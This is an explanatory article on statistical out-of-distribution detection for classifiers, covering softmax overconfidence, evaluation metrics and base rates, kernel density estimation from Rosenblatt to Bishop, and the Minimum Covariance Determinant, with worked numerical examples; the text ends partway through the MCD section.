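# Maximum Mean Discrepancy, kernel density estimation and the Minimum Covariance Determinant for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

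## How to tell that an input is unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs to a machine-learning model that come from a different distribution than its training data. Inputs from the same distribution are called in-distribution. The distinction matters most for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, because they do this even when the input is unlike the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warned in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that such failures often happen without any sign of error, so a diagnostic model can keep giving confident diagnoses for cases that a doctor should see.

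Researchers use three older statistical methods to detect inputs unlike the training data. Kernel density estimation (KDE) measures how dense the training data is near an input. The Minimum Covariance Determinant (MCD) estimates the centre and spread of the training data without letting outliers distort them, so an input's distance from the centre can measure how unusual it is. Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference between two whole datasets.

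### Confident labels for unfamiliar inputs

A neural network that distinguishes K classes ends in K numbers, the class scores (also called logits) $f_1, \dots, f_K$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

A standard classifier returns the class with the largest $p_i$ and has no output for "none of these", so it labels every input of the right size, whether the input is a photograph or static.

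The largest $p_i$ is an unreliable measure of certainty because it depends only on the gaps between the scores. Suppose a network gives an image the scores 4, 2 and 0 for cat, dog and horse. Softmax turns these into 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The scores −6, −8 and −10 give the same probabilities, although each is 10 lower. The exponential also magnifies small differences, so raising the cat score from 4 to 6 increases its probability from 0.87 to 0.98. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network they had trained on handwritten digits, its average probability for the predicted digit was 91%.

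Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that when almost any input to a ReLU network is multiplied by an ever larger factor, the top class probability approaches 1, under a mild condition on the weights. A ReLU network is built from units that replace negative values with zero. It divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Once the factor is large enough, the scaled input stays inside one region, and the gap between the top score and the others grows linearly with the factor.

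The theorem's relevance to images is disputed. Pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled up forever, and Hein and colleagues note that the result does not apply directly. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) goes further and argues that the idea of confidence growing without limit is misleading, since a digit with magnified pixels is hardly the kind of foreign input that people worry about. Measurements on real images fall between the two positions. A network that Hein and colleagues trained on photographs of animals and vehicles had a mean top probability of 0.949 on new photographs of the same kind and 0.800 on pictures of house numbers. Hendrycks and Gimpel built their baseline detector on this kind of drop, but 0.800 is still high for a picture that belongs to none of the classes.

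A classifier can confidently label an input unlike its training data partly because training rewards it only for telling its own classes apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that separates cats from dogs. The network may confidently label an airplane as one of the two if the airplane happens to have the visual property the network uses to tell them apart.

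### Near and far

Much of the research uses the same few public image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains photographed digits. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), and CIFAR-100 has the same format with a hundred other classes.

| Dataset | Numbers per image | Training images | Test images |
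|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 = 784 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| SVHN | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 | 604,388 | 26,032 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions because each of its 32 × 32 pixels has a red, green and blue value. The dataset has 5,000 training images per class from which to estimate how that class varies along these dimensions. SVHN and CIFAR-10 are a convenient pair for testing because their images have the same format, so a network built for one accepts the other unchanged.

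For a CIFAR-10 classifier, SVHN and MNIST are far OOD because they plainly do not resemble the training data. CIFAR-100 is near OOD. Its classes are different, but some are similar to CIFAR-10's (CIFAR-100 has a pickup truck class, and CIFAR-10 has automobile and truck classes). Both datasets also come from the same larger pool of web images, so lighting, framing and resolution do little to distinguish them. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) tried to tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images themselves and estimated that people also make mistakes on this task.

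What counts as "near" OOD depends on the dataset. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç and colleagues, 2026) describes near OOD inputs as semantically or visually closer to the training classes. That works for CIFAR-10, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes so varied that closeness in meaning is hard to judge. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the standard benchmark, therefore sorted the OOD sets for ImageNet by how badly existing detectors did on them, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses that split. On ImageNet, "near" means little more than that detectors available in 2023 did badly on these inputs, so low scores on them partly reflect how the sets were chosen.

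Definitions of OOD also vary. Zhang and colleagues define a distribution as OOD when nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has practically none, and they count a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution because the label "dog" still fits. A simpler statistical definition counts any input from a different distribution as OOD, including the blurred dog. This definition suits MMD, which compares two sets of images without their labels and so cannot distinguish a new class from a new camera.

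### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector consists of a score $S(x)$, which should be higher the less an input resembles the training data, and a threshold $\lambda$. It raises an alarm when $S(x) \ge \lambda$. Choosing $\lambda$ requires in-distribution data that was not used in training. A network has adapted to its training images, and a density estimate places a kernel on each one, so these images score lower than new images of the same kind. With 1,000 held-out images, one can set $\lambda$ so that 50 of them score above it. The detector will then raise an alarm on about 5% of future in-distribution inputs, give or take 1.4 percentage points because the held-out images are a random sample.

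That 5% is the false alarm rate, the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither is very informative alone. The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, so guessing gives 50%. If three in-distribution inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two OOD inputs score 3 and 5, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 83%.

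AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide poor results at the useful ones. Many papers therefore also report the false alarm rate at 95% detection (FPR95). *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) gives both figures for the baseline detector on CIFAR-10, averaged over several OOD sets. The AUROC was 89.3%, but the detector had to flag 34.9% of the ordinary images to catch 95% of the OOD ones.

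Papers disagree about which class is "positive" when they report FPR95, so their figures are comparable only if they use the same convention. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat in-distribution images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution images. Li and colleagues use the same convention when they report that scores based on the class probabilities or logits missed more than 60% of OOD images on average across 14 ImageNet models.

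None of these measures depends on how common OOD inputs are, and in practice that often decides whether a detector is of any use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming images are OOD. A detector with 95% detection and a 5% false alarm rate raises 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are right. At the 34.9% false alarm rate of the CIFAR-10 baseline there would be about 3,455 false alarms, and fewer than 3% would be right. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of inputs is OOD,

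$$\text{share of true alarms} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{detection rate}}{\pi \cdot \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{false alarm rate}}$$

The false alarm rate has to fall below 1% for half of the alarms to be true at $\pi = 1\%$. Security researchers have known about this problem since Stefan Axelsson described it for network intrusion in 2000, but Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained that the field still had not absorbed it. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, also calculates that if 1% of images are synthetic, only 13% of its ensemble's alarms would be true, against 57% for a detector whose false alarm rate was 9.4 times lower. Benchmarks rarely show the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, tested with one OOD image for every five ordinary ones, a far higher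 proportion than most deployed systems would meet.

### One input or a batch

KDE and MCD produce a score for a single input, which suits a system that must decide whether to act on each image as it arrives. MMD produces one number for a pair of sets, such as 1,000 training images and the 1,000 images that arrived today. In one study, Liang and colleagues scored images one at a time with a softmax-based detector and used MMD to measure how far each OOD collection as a whole lay from CIFAR-100. Images from collections with a smaller MMD tended to be harder to detect.

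Testing a batch of inputs together can reveal a shift that no single input shows. Suppose some property of the images has shifted by a fifth of its standard deviation. A detector that scores each image separately on this property has an AUROC of 56%, barely better than guessing. But the average over 400 independent images has shifted by four times its standard error, which almost never happens by chance. This advantage disappears when most of the batch is ordinary, because one bizarre image among a thousand hardly changes the average. An alarm about the batch also doesn't identify the image responsible. A batch can differ from the training data even when each image in it is familiar. For example, a thousand ordinary CIFAR-10 cats differ clearly from a training set with ten equal classes.

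Scores for single inputs measure how rare an input is in the training data, which is only a proxy for whether it came from a different distribution. Li and colleagues point out that the odds that an input is OOD depend on its density under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the training distribution. KDE, for instance, estimates only the second of these. In their one-dimensional illustration, the training data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the OOD data follow an equally wide one centred on 2. The values 2 and −2 are equally rare in the training data, but 2 is about seven times as likely under the OOD curve as under the training curve, while −2 is about 400 times less likely. A density score treats the two values alike, and the training data contain no information that could correct this.

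### Pixels or features

All three methods work on lists of numbers. An image can be represented as its raw pixels (3,072 values for a CIFAR-10 image) or as its features, which are the activations a network computes for the image at a hidden layer, usually the last one before the class scores. ResNet-18, a common network of modest size, has 512 features at that layer. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left can change most of its pixel values but barely change its features, so distance between features tends to reflect differences in content more closely than distance between pixels does.

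A classifier's features can fail to separate new inputs from the training data if the classifier never had to learn the difference. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, then gave it images of dogs. The dogs' features fell mostly among those of the cats, because training had not required the network to distinguish the two.

Distances in pixel space and feature space differ most sharply for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The change can be too small for a person to notice. An adversarial image lies close to the original in pixel space, but its features must differ because the class scores are a function of the features. Hein and colleagues add that adversarial examples typically lie off the thin region of pixel space that natural images occupy, which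 makes them OOD even though they are close to the originals. They were an attractive early test for detectors, especially because experimenters can make as many as they need and the classifier's own confidence is useless for detecting them. When Hein and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images by at most a tenth of the pixel range, their ordinarily trained network had a mean top probability of 1.000 on the results. Using its confidence as a detector gave an AUROC of 3.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the network was nearly always more confident on the altered images than on the genuine ones.

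### The Gaussian kernel

KDE and MMD share one ingredient that MCD does without. A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two inputs, and the most common choice here is the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\lVert x - x' \rVert$ is the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values or features, and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. Identical inputs have similarity 1. At a distance of one bandwidth the similarity is 0.607, and at three bandwidths it is 0.011. KDE averages the similarities between an input and the training points. MMD compares the average similarity within two sets with the average similarity between them.

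The Gaussian kernel fades to zero with distance, so a classifier built on it behaves in the opposite way to a ReLU network far from the training data. Hein and colleagues show that when the class scores are weighted sums of Gaussian kernels on the training points, an input far from all of those points gets nearly the same probability for every class, about 10% each for ten classes. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how far away the input must be. Two images at distance 3 have a similarity of 0.011 when $\sigma = 1$ and 0.607 when $\sigma = 3$.

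## Kernel density estimation and its first use with neural networks, 1956 to 1994

Kernel density estimation (KDE) uses kernels to estimate a probability density. For a single measurement, the density $f(x)$ is roughly the probability of a value in a short interval around $x$, divided by the interval's length. It is high where data points are close together and, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. In the 1950s and 1960s, statisticians worked out how to estimate it from a sample. In 1994 Christopher Bishop, a neural network researcher at Aston University, used KDE to judge when a network's outputs can be trusted.

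### From counting to kernels

The most direct way to estimate a density at $x$ is to count the observations near $x$. Rosenblatt (1956), in *Remarks on Some Nonparametric Estimates of a Density Function*, took the share of the sample within a distance $h$ of $x$ and divided it by the length of that interval, $2h$. According to Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, Fix and Hodges first proposed estimates of this kind in 1951 to sort observations into groups without assuming a particular distribution. The drawback is that the estimate jumps as $x$ moves, because each observation counts fully inside the interval and not at all outside it.

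Rosenblatt therefore also considered weights that depend on the distance from $x$, which make the estimate as smooth as the weights. In *On Estimation of a Probability Density Function and Mode*, Parzen (1962) constructed estimates that converge on the true density as the sample grows, and the distribution of their errors approaches a bell curve. Many papers still call the method "Parzen windows".

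With Gaussian weights and training points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the estimate is

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{h\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the bandwidth, written as $\sigma$ in the Gaussian kernel above (statisticians usually reserve $\sigma$ for a standard deviation). The exponential is the similarity between $x$ and one training point. Dividing by $h\sqrt{2\pi}$ gives each kernel an area of 1, and dividing by $n$ averages the kernels, so the estimate also has area 1, as a density must. Silverman describes the result as a sum of bumps, one on each observation.

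With four training points at 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 and a bandwidth of 0.5, the value 1.8 lies 1.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 1.4 bandwidths from the training points, so its similarities to them are 0.278, 0.835, 0.923 and 0.375. They add up to 2.41, and dividing by $4 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{2\pi} = 5.01$ gives a density of 0.48. The value 4.0 is three bandwidths from the nearest training point and six from the farthest. Its similarities add up to 0.0114, and its density is 0.0023, about 210 times lower. The training point at 2.5 contributes 97% of that density.

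For inputs with $d$ dimensions, straight-line distance replaces the difference, and the scaling factor changes so that each bump still has volume 1:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{n\,h^d(2\pi)^{d/2}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

Cacoullos (1966) treated this case in *Estimation of a multivariate density*. The factor in front of the sum is the same for every input, so a detector that only needs to rank inputs can ignore it and use the average similarity to the training points.

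### Too narrow and too wide

The bandwidth matters far more than the exact shape of the kernel. The table uses the same four training points with three bandwidths, and gives the estimated density at 2.0 (a training point), 1.8 (between two training points) and 4.0 (well outside the data).

| Bandwidth | Density at 2.0 | Density at 1.8 | Density at 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.99 | 0.0007 | practically 0 |
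| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.0023 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.072 |

With a bandwidth of 0.05, the estimate consists of four separate spikes, and the density at 1.8 is about 3,000 times lower than at 2.0, even though 1.8 lies in the middle of the data. A detector with this bandwidth would flag almost every new input. With a bandwidth of 5, the bumps merge into one broad hill, and the density at 4.0 is nearly as high as at 1.8.

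Real data often have a crowded middle and a sparse tail, and no single bandwidth suits both. Silverman shows this with the lengths of 86 spells of psychiatric treatment, which range from 1 to 737 days. A bandwidth of 20 days left the estimate noisy in the tail, while one of 60 days still left a slight bump there and made the main group look too wide. The noise would matter for detection, which depends on densities in the tail. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 20 days, the estimated density is 12 times lower at 690 days than at 640, only because one patient in the sample happened to stay for 640 days.

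Rosenblatt proved that every non-negative density estimate is biased for some continuous density. If one were unbiased for all of them, the area under it over any interval would be an unbiased estimate of that interval's probability. The only such estimate that treats all observations alike is the share of the sample in the interval. But that share jumps when an endpoint of the interval passes an observation, while the area under a density curve changes continuously.

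The size of the error follows from two opposing effects. Averaged over all the samples one might have drawn, the estimate equals the true density blurred by the kernel. For a Gaussian kernel and a small bandwidth,

$$\text{average of } \hat f(x) \approx f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 f''(x)$$

The second term is the bias. It depends on the curvature $f''(x)$, which is negative at a peak and positive in the tails, so KDE flattens peaks and raises tails. If the data follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and $h = 0.5$, the estimate averages 11% below the true density at the centre and 4.4 times the true density at a distance of 4 from the centre. The overestimate in the tails makes unusual inputs look more ordinary than they are.

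A smaller bandwidth reduces the bias, but then fewer training points contribute to the estimate at any one place, and it varies more from sample to sample. Its variance is roughly $f(x)/(2\sqrt{\pi}\,nh)$. Adding the squared bias gives the mean squared error:

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{h^4 f''(x)^2}{4} + \frac{f(x)}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,nh}$$

The first term grows with $h$ and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best $h$ is proportional to $n^{-1/5}$ and that the error then falls as $n^{-4/5}$, the rates Rosenblatt found. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 18 times as much data, compared with ten times for an ordinary average. The rate gets worse with every added dimension, which is a serious obstacle for raw images.

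Devroye and Penrod (1984), in *The consistency of automatic kernel density estimates*, give conditions under which the estimate's largest error anywhere goes to zero. The bandwidth $h$ must shrink as data accumulate, but slowly enough that $nh^d$ grows faster than $\log n$. $nh^d$ is proportional to the number of training points within about one bandwidth of a typical location, so that number must keep growing even as the bandwidth shrinks.

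### Choosing the bandwidth

The formula for the best bandwidth contains the density and its curvature, which nobody knows in advance. The usual rule of thumb, Silverman's rule, inserts the values for a bell curve with the same standard deviation $s$ as the data. In one dimension this gives

$$h = 1.06\, s\, n^{-1/5}$$

For the four training points, $s$ is 0.65 and the rule gives a bandwidth of 0.52, close to the one in the example. A common variant lowers the constant to 0.9. It also replaces $s$ with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) divided by 1.34 when that is smaller, so that a few extreme values do not inflate the bandwidth.

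The rule works badly when the data form separate clusters, as the classes of a classifier often do. Suppose 1,000 points are split equally between two bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred on −5 and 5. The standard deviation of the whole set is 5.1, mostly because of the gap between the clusters, and the rule gives a bandwidth of 1.36. Applied to one cluster alone, it gives 0.31. The wider bandwidth spreads each cluster's estimated density into part of the empty space around it, where a detector should flag inputs.

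Another method makes no assumption about shape and asks how well the estimate predicts data it has not seen. One removes a training point $x_j$, computes the density $\hat f_{-j}(x_j)$ at its location from the remaining points, repeats this for every point, and picks the bandwidth that maximises the average logarithm:

$$L(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \hat f_{-j}(x_j)$$

This is the leave-one-out likelihood. *On the relationship between stability of extreme order statistics and convergence* (Broniatowski and colleagues, 1989) traces it to Habbema, Hermans and van den Broek in 1974 and Duin in 1976. Each point's own bump must be left out because otherwise $L(h)$ would grow without limit as the bandwidth shrank to zero, and the best-scoring estimate would be a set of infinitely thin spikes on the training data. For the four points, the leave-one-out likelihood is highest at a bandwidth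 of about 0.73.

One stray training point can make this method choose a bandwidth that is much too wide. If we add a fifth point at 10 to the four, any narrow bandwidth gives it a density close to zero when it is left out, and the logarithm of that density is a large negative number. The bandwidth that maximises $L(h)$ jumps from 0.73 to about 4, and the estimate then hardly distinguishes 1.8 from 4.0. Broniatowski and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, the estimate with this bandwidth converges on the true density if and only if the most extreme values in the sample settle into a predictable pattern as the sample grows. The extreme values of long-tailed distributions do not settle in this way.

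### From a density to a detector

To use KDE as a detector, one flags inputs whose estimated density falls below a threshold. The threshold can come from the same leave-one-out densities, so no data has to be held out. For a false alarm rate of about 5%, one sets it so that 5% of the values $\hat f_{-j}(x_j)$ fall below it. In the small example, the training point at 1.0 has a density of 0.35 with its own bump and 0.20 without it. The lower value is the density a new input there would get from the other three points. The leave-one-out densities of the four points are 0.20, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.20. With the threshold at 0.20, the detector accepts everything between about 0.63 and 2.87 and flags the rest, including 4.0.

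A classifier's training data have class labels, so one can estimate either a single density for all the data or a separate density for each class. Suppose 1.0 and 1.5 belong to class A, and 2.0 and 2.5 to class B. At 2.4, the density of all the data is 0.38, which is unremarkable, but the density of class A is only 0.087, against 0.68 for class B. If the classifier labels an input at 2.4 as A, the density of class A shows that the label is suspicious, while the single density does not. However, each class has only a fraction of the training points, so its density estimate is noisier.

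One can also compare an input with every class and flag it only if it fits none. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) frames this as a hypothesis test against K class densities. The designer sets in advance the largest share of legitimate objects the test may reject, for example half a percent.

KDE requires almost no computation in training but a lot afterwards, because it stores the whole training set and evaluates one kernel per training point for each new input. For a CIFAR-10 image in pixel form, that means 50,000 kernels with 3,072 squared differences each, about 154 million in all. Using only training images from the predicted class cuts this to 15 million. Computing the leave-one-out likelihood for a single candidate bandwidth requires about 1.25 billion distances, one for each pair of training images. A mixture of fewer, broader Gaussians takes much less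 computation to evaluate. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, let such a mixture grow during training on normal data and used it to find epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

### Bishop's argument for measuring novelty

By the early 1990s engineers wanted to use neural networks in industrial plants but had trouble showing that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) wrote that one important potential source of error is inputs that differ significantly from the training data. He proposed estimating the density of the training inputs and distrusting the network's output where that density is low.

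The reason lies in how networks learn. A network that predicts a number, such as the amount of oil in a pipe, typically learns by minimising its average squared error on the training data. With plenty of data, the part of this average that training can reduce is

$$\int \big(y(x) - t(x)\big)^2 f(x)\,dx$$

where $y(x)$ is the network's output, $t(x)$ is the correct average answer for input $x$, and $f(x)$ is the density of the training inputs. Errors count in proportion to the density. Being wrong by 10 in a region that holds 0.01% of the training inputs costs no more than being wrong by 0.1 everywhere. Where the density is practically zero, training puts no pressure on the output at all, and whatever the network computes there is a by-product of fitting the data elsewhere.

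The network's class probabilities cannot replace this check. In *Neural Networks* (1995) Bishop describes a reject option, in which the system passes an input to a human expert if the largest class probability is below a threshold. This catches inputs in regions where the classes overlap. But by Bayes' theorem a class probability is the density of that class, weighted by how common the class is, divided by the density of all classes together. Because of this division, the probability does not show how rare the input is. For example, if two equally common classes follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 2, the correct probability of the second class at 6 is 99.995%, although the density of that class there is only 0.00013. The probability is right if the input must belong to one of the two classes, but it does not show that the input may belong to neither.

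Bishop examined how the reliability of a network's outputs depends on the novelty of its inputs, and demonstrated the novelty measure on pipelines that carry oil, water and gas together. *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) describes the task as monitoring these flows from outside the pipe. Instruments send gamma rays through the pipe along several lines, and a network infers from the readings how the three substances are arranged and how much of each there is. *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks* notes that the wide variety of possible arrangements makes the amounts hard to work out. This variety also makes novel inputs a realistic danger, because a flow can have an arrangement missing from the training data.

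The problem suits density estimation unusually well. The *Archive of the 3 Phase Oil Data* contains a synthetic dataset of the same kind, with 12 measurements per example and three arrangements (layers, nested rings and an even mixture). Within each arrangement only the fractions of oil and water vary, so the examples lie on two-dimensional sheets in the 12-dimensional space. A thousand training examples can cover these sheets fairly densely, and readings from a fourth arrangement could fall in the empty space between them. A CIFAR-10 image has 256 times as many numbers and far more ways to vary, so success on pipeline data is weak evidence that the method would work on photographs.

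Smyth addressed the same weakness in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*. He studied fault monitoring at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and found novelty an especially serious problem when the available knowledge and data are enough to define only some of the classes.

### When a density threshold is the right test

Bishop treated novelty detection as a choice between two explanations of an input: it comes from the training density $f$, or it comes from some other density $q$. If a fraction $\pi$ of inputs is novel, the probability that a given input is novel is

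$$P(\text{novel} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi) f(x)}$$

As in the earlier example of the two bell curves, the probability that $x$ is novel depends on the likelihood ratio, $q(x)/f(x)$. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) points out that $q$ is hard to obtain. Bishop assumed that novel inputs are spread evenly over some region of the input space. This makes $q(x)$ constant, so the probability of novelty depends on $x$ only through $f(x)$, and a threshold on the training density is the right test.

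In the four-point example, suppose novel inputs are spread evenly between −10 and 10, so $q = 0.05$ throughout. An input at 4.0, where the training density is 0.0023, has an 18% chance of being novel if one input in a hundred is novel, and a 71% chance if one in ten is. The order of the inputs from most to least suspicious is the same in both cases. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) use this in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* to extend Bishop's result, showing that ranking inputs by training density also gives the highest possible AUROC when novel inputs are evenly spread.

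Many later detectors make the same assumption without stating it. *FLatS* (2023) argues that most distance-based detectors in effect estimate only the training density, and therefore treat OOD inputs as evenly spread.

Whether novel inputs are "evenly spread" also depends on the units of measurement. Järve and colleagues illustrate how a change of scale can reverse which of two points has the higher density. If waiting times in hours have the density $e^{-x}$, a wait of 0.3 hours has a higher density than a wait of 2 hours (0.74 against 0.14). If one records the logarithm of the waiting time instead, the densities are 0.22 and 0.27, so the shorter wait becomes the more unusual of the two. The change of scale loses no information, and it would not affect a likelihood ratio because it multiplies $q$ and $f$ by the same factor. Järve and colleagues suspect that some change of coordinates always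 makes the novel inputs evenly spread, but they don't prove it, and finding the right one would seem to require knowing where the novel inputs lie.

When the assumption is false, even exact knowledge of the training density may not help, as *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) argues. Suppose the training data follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the novel inputs follow one with the same centre and half the width. Most novel inputs then fall where the training data are densest. A density threshold with a 5% false alarm rate catches fewer than one in 10,000 of them, and its AUROC is 30%, worse than guessing. The best test in this case would flag the inputs nearest the centre. Checking the detector on ordinary data would not reveal the failure, because the false alarm rate depends only on the training distribution and is still 5%.

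## The Minimum Covariance Determinant, 1984 to 1999

KDE keeps every training point and assumes nothing about the shape of the data. An approach that needs less computation summarises the training data by a centre and a spread, and scores an input by its distance from the centre. But a few outliers in the training data can distort both the centre and the spread. The Belgian statistician Peter Rousseeuw proposed the Minimum Covariance Determinant (MCD) in 1984 as a remedy, and in 1999 he and Katrien Van Driessen published an algorithm that made it usable on large datasets.

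### The Mahalanobis distance

For a single measurement, one can express how unusual a value is as its number of standard deviations from the mean. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to several measurements:

$$\text{MD}(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the list of means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each measurement on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. Multiplying by the inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales each direction by the data's spread in that direction.

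Suppose two measurements both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the centre, but the Mahalanobis distance of (2, 2) is 2.05, while that of (2, −2) is 8.94, because the two measurements almost never move in opposite directions. Checking each measurement separately would miss how unusual (2, −2) is, since each coordinate is only two standard deviations from its mean.

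If the data follow a Gaussian distribution, the density at $x$ is proportional to $\exp(-\text{MD}(x)^2/2)$, so a threshold on the Mahalanobis distance is equivalent to a threshold on the density. The Mahalanobis detector also needs far less storage than KDE. For nine measurements, it stores 9 means and 45 distinct variances and covariances, however many training points there are.

The Gaussian assumption also gives a threshold. In $d$ dimensions the squared distance follows the chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of $d$ squared independent standard normal variables. The usual cut-off is $\sqrt{\chi^2_{d,0.975}}$, the distance that 97.5% of Gaussian data stay within, so the false alarm rate is 2.5%. The cut-off is 2.24 for one measurement, 2.72 for two and 4.36 for nine, because each added measurement contributes to the squared distance.

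### How outliers hide themselves

In practice one has to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from data that may contain outliers. Suppose the data are 9.8, 10.0, 10.1, 10.3, 30 and 31. The first four values agree closely, and the last two are plainly wrong. The mean of all six is 16.9 and the standard deviation is 10.6, so 30 and 31 lie only 1.2 and 1.3 standard deviations from the mean, well below the cut-off of 2.24.

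Statisticians call this masking. The outliers pull the mean towards them and inflate the standard deviation, and both effects reduce their measured distance from the mean. In a sample of six, no value can be more than 2.04 sample standard deviations from the mean, so a cut-off of 2.24 cannot flag any value, however large. The four values closest together have a mean of 10.05 and a standard deviation of 0.21, which puts 30 about 96 standard deviations from their mean.

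Masking is harder to notice in data with many variables, because nobody can see the outliers in a plot. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) describes an example from a Philips factory that pressed thin metal parts for television sets. Engineers measured nine characteristics of 677 parts from a new production line. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances suggested a few isolated outliers. Distances based on MCD showed that parts 491 to 565, about 11% of the total, deviated strongly as a group, and also showed a marked change after the first 100 parts.

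Outliers can also create a correlation that is absent from the rest of the data. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, analysed the malic acid and proline content of 59 Italian wines of one type. The ordinary correlation was −0.37, but the MCD estimate was 0.10, because a few unusual wines had caused the apparent trend. The ordinary distances identified three mild outliers, while the robust distances identified eight.

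These outliers do less damage to KDE. If 30 and 31 are in the training data, they add two small bumps to the density, and the detector may then accept inputs near 30 and 31 that it should flag. The estimate around 10 keeps its shape. In a method with a single centre and spread, the same two values change the distance of every input.

### The subset with the smallest determinant

According to comments in the source code of the statistics package *rrcov*, MCD first appeared on page 877 of Rousseeuw's 1984 article on a related regression method. Given $n$ data points, MCD finds the subset of $h$ points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, where $h$ is a chosen number between $n/2$ and $n$. The mean of that subset is the estimate of the centre, and its covariance matrix, multiplied by a correction factor, is the estimate of the spread.

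The determinant is a single number that measures how much space a cloud of points occupies. The points within Mahalanobis distance $r$ of the centre form an ellipsoid with volume

$$V = v_d\, r^d \sqrt{\det \Sigma}$$

where $v_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The determinant is therefore proportional to the squared volume, and the subset with the smallest determinant is the most compact one. In the example with two measurements, the determinant is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. Without the correlation it would be 1, and the ellipse would have 2.3 times the area.

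With one measurement, the determinant is just the variance. Six values have 15 subsets of four, but only the three made of neighbouring values can have the smallest variance:

| Subset | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8, 10.0, 10.1, 10.3 | 10.05 | 0.043 |
| 10.0, 10.1, 10.3, 30 | 15.1 | 98.7 |
| 10.1, 10.3, 30, 31 | 20.35 | 137.5 |

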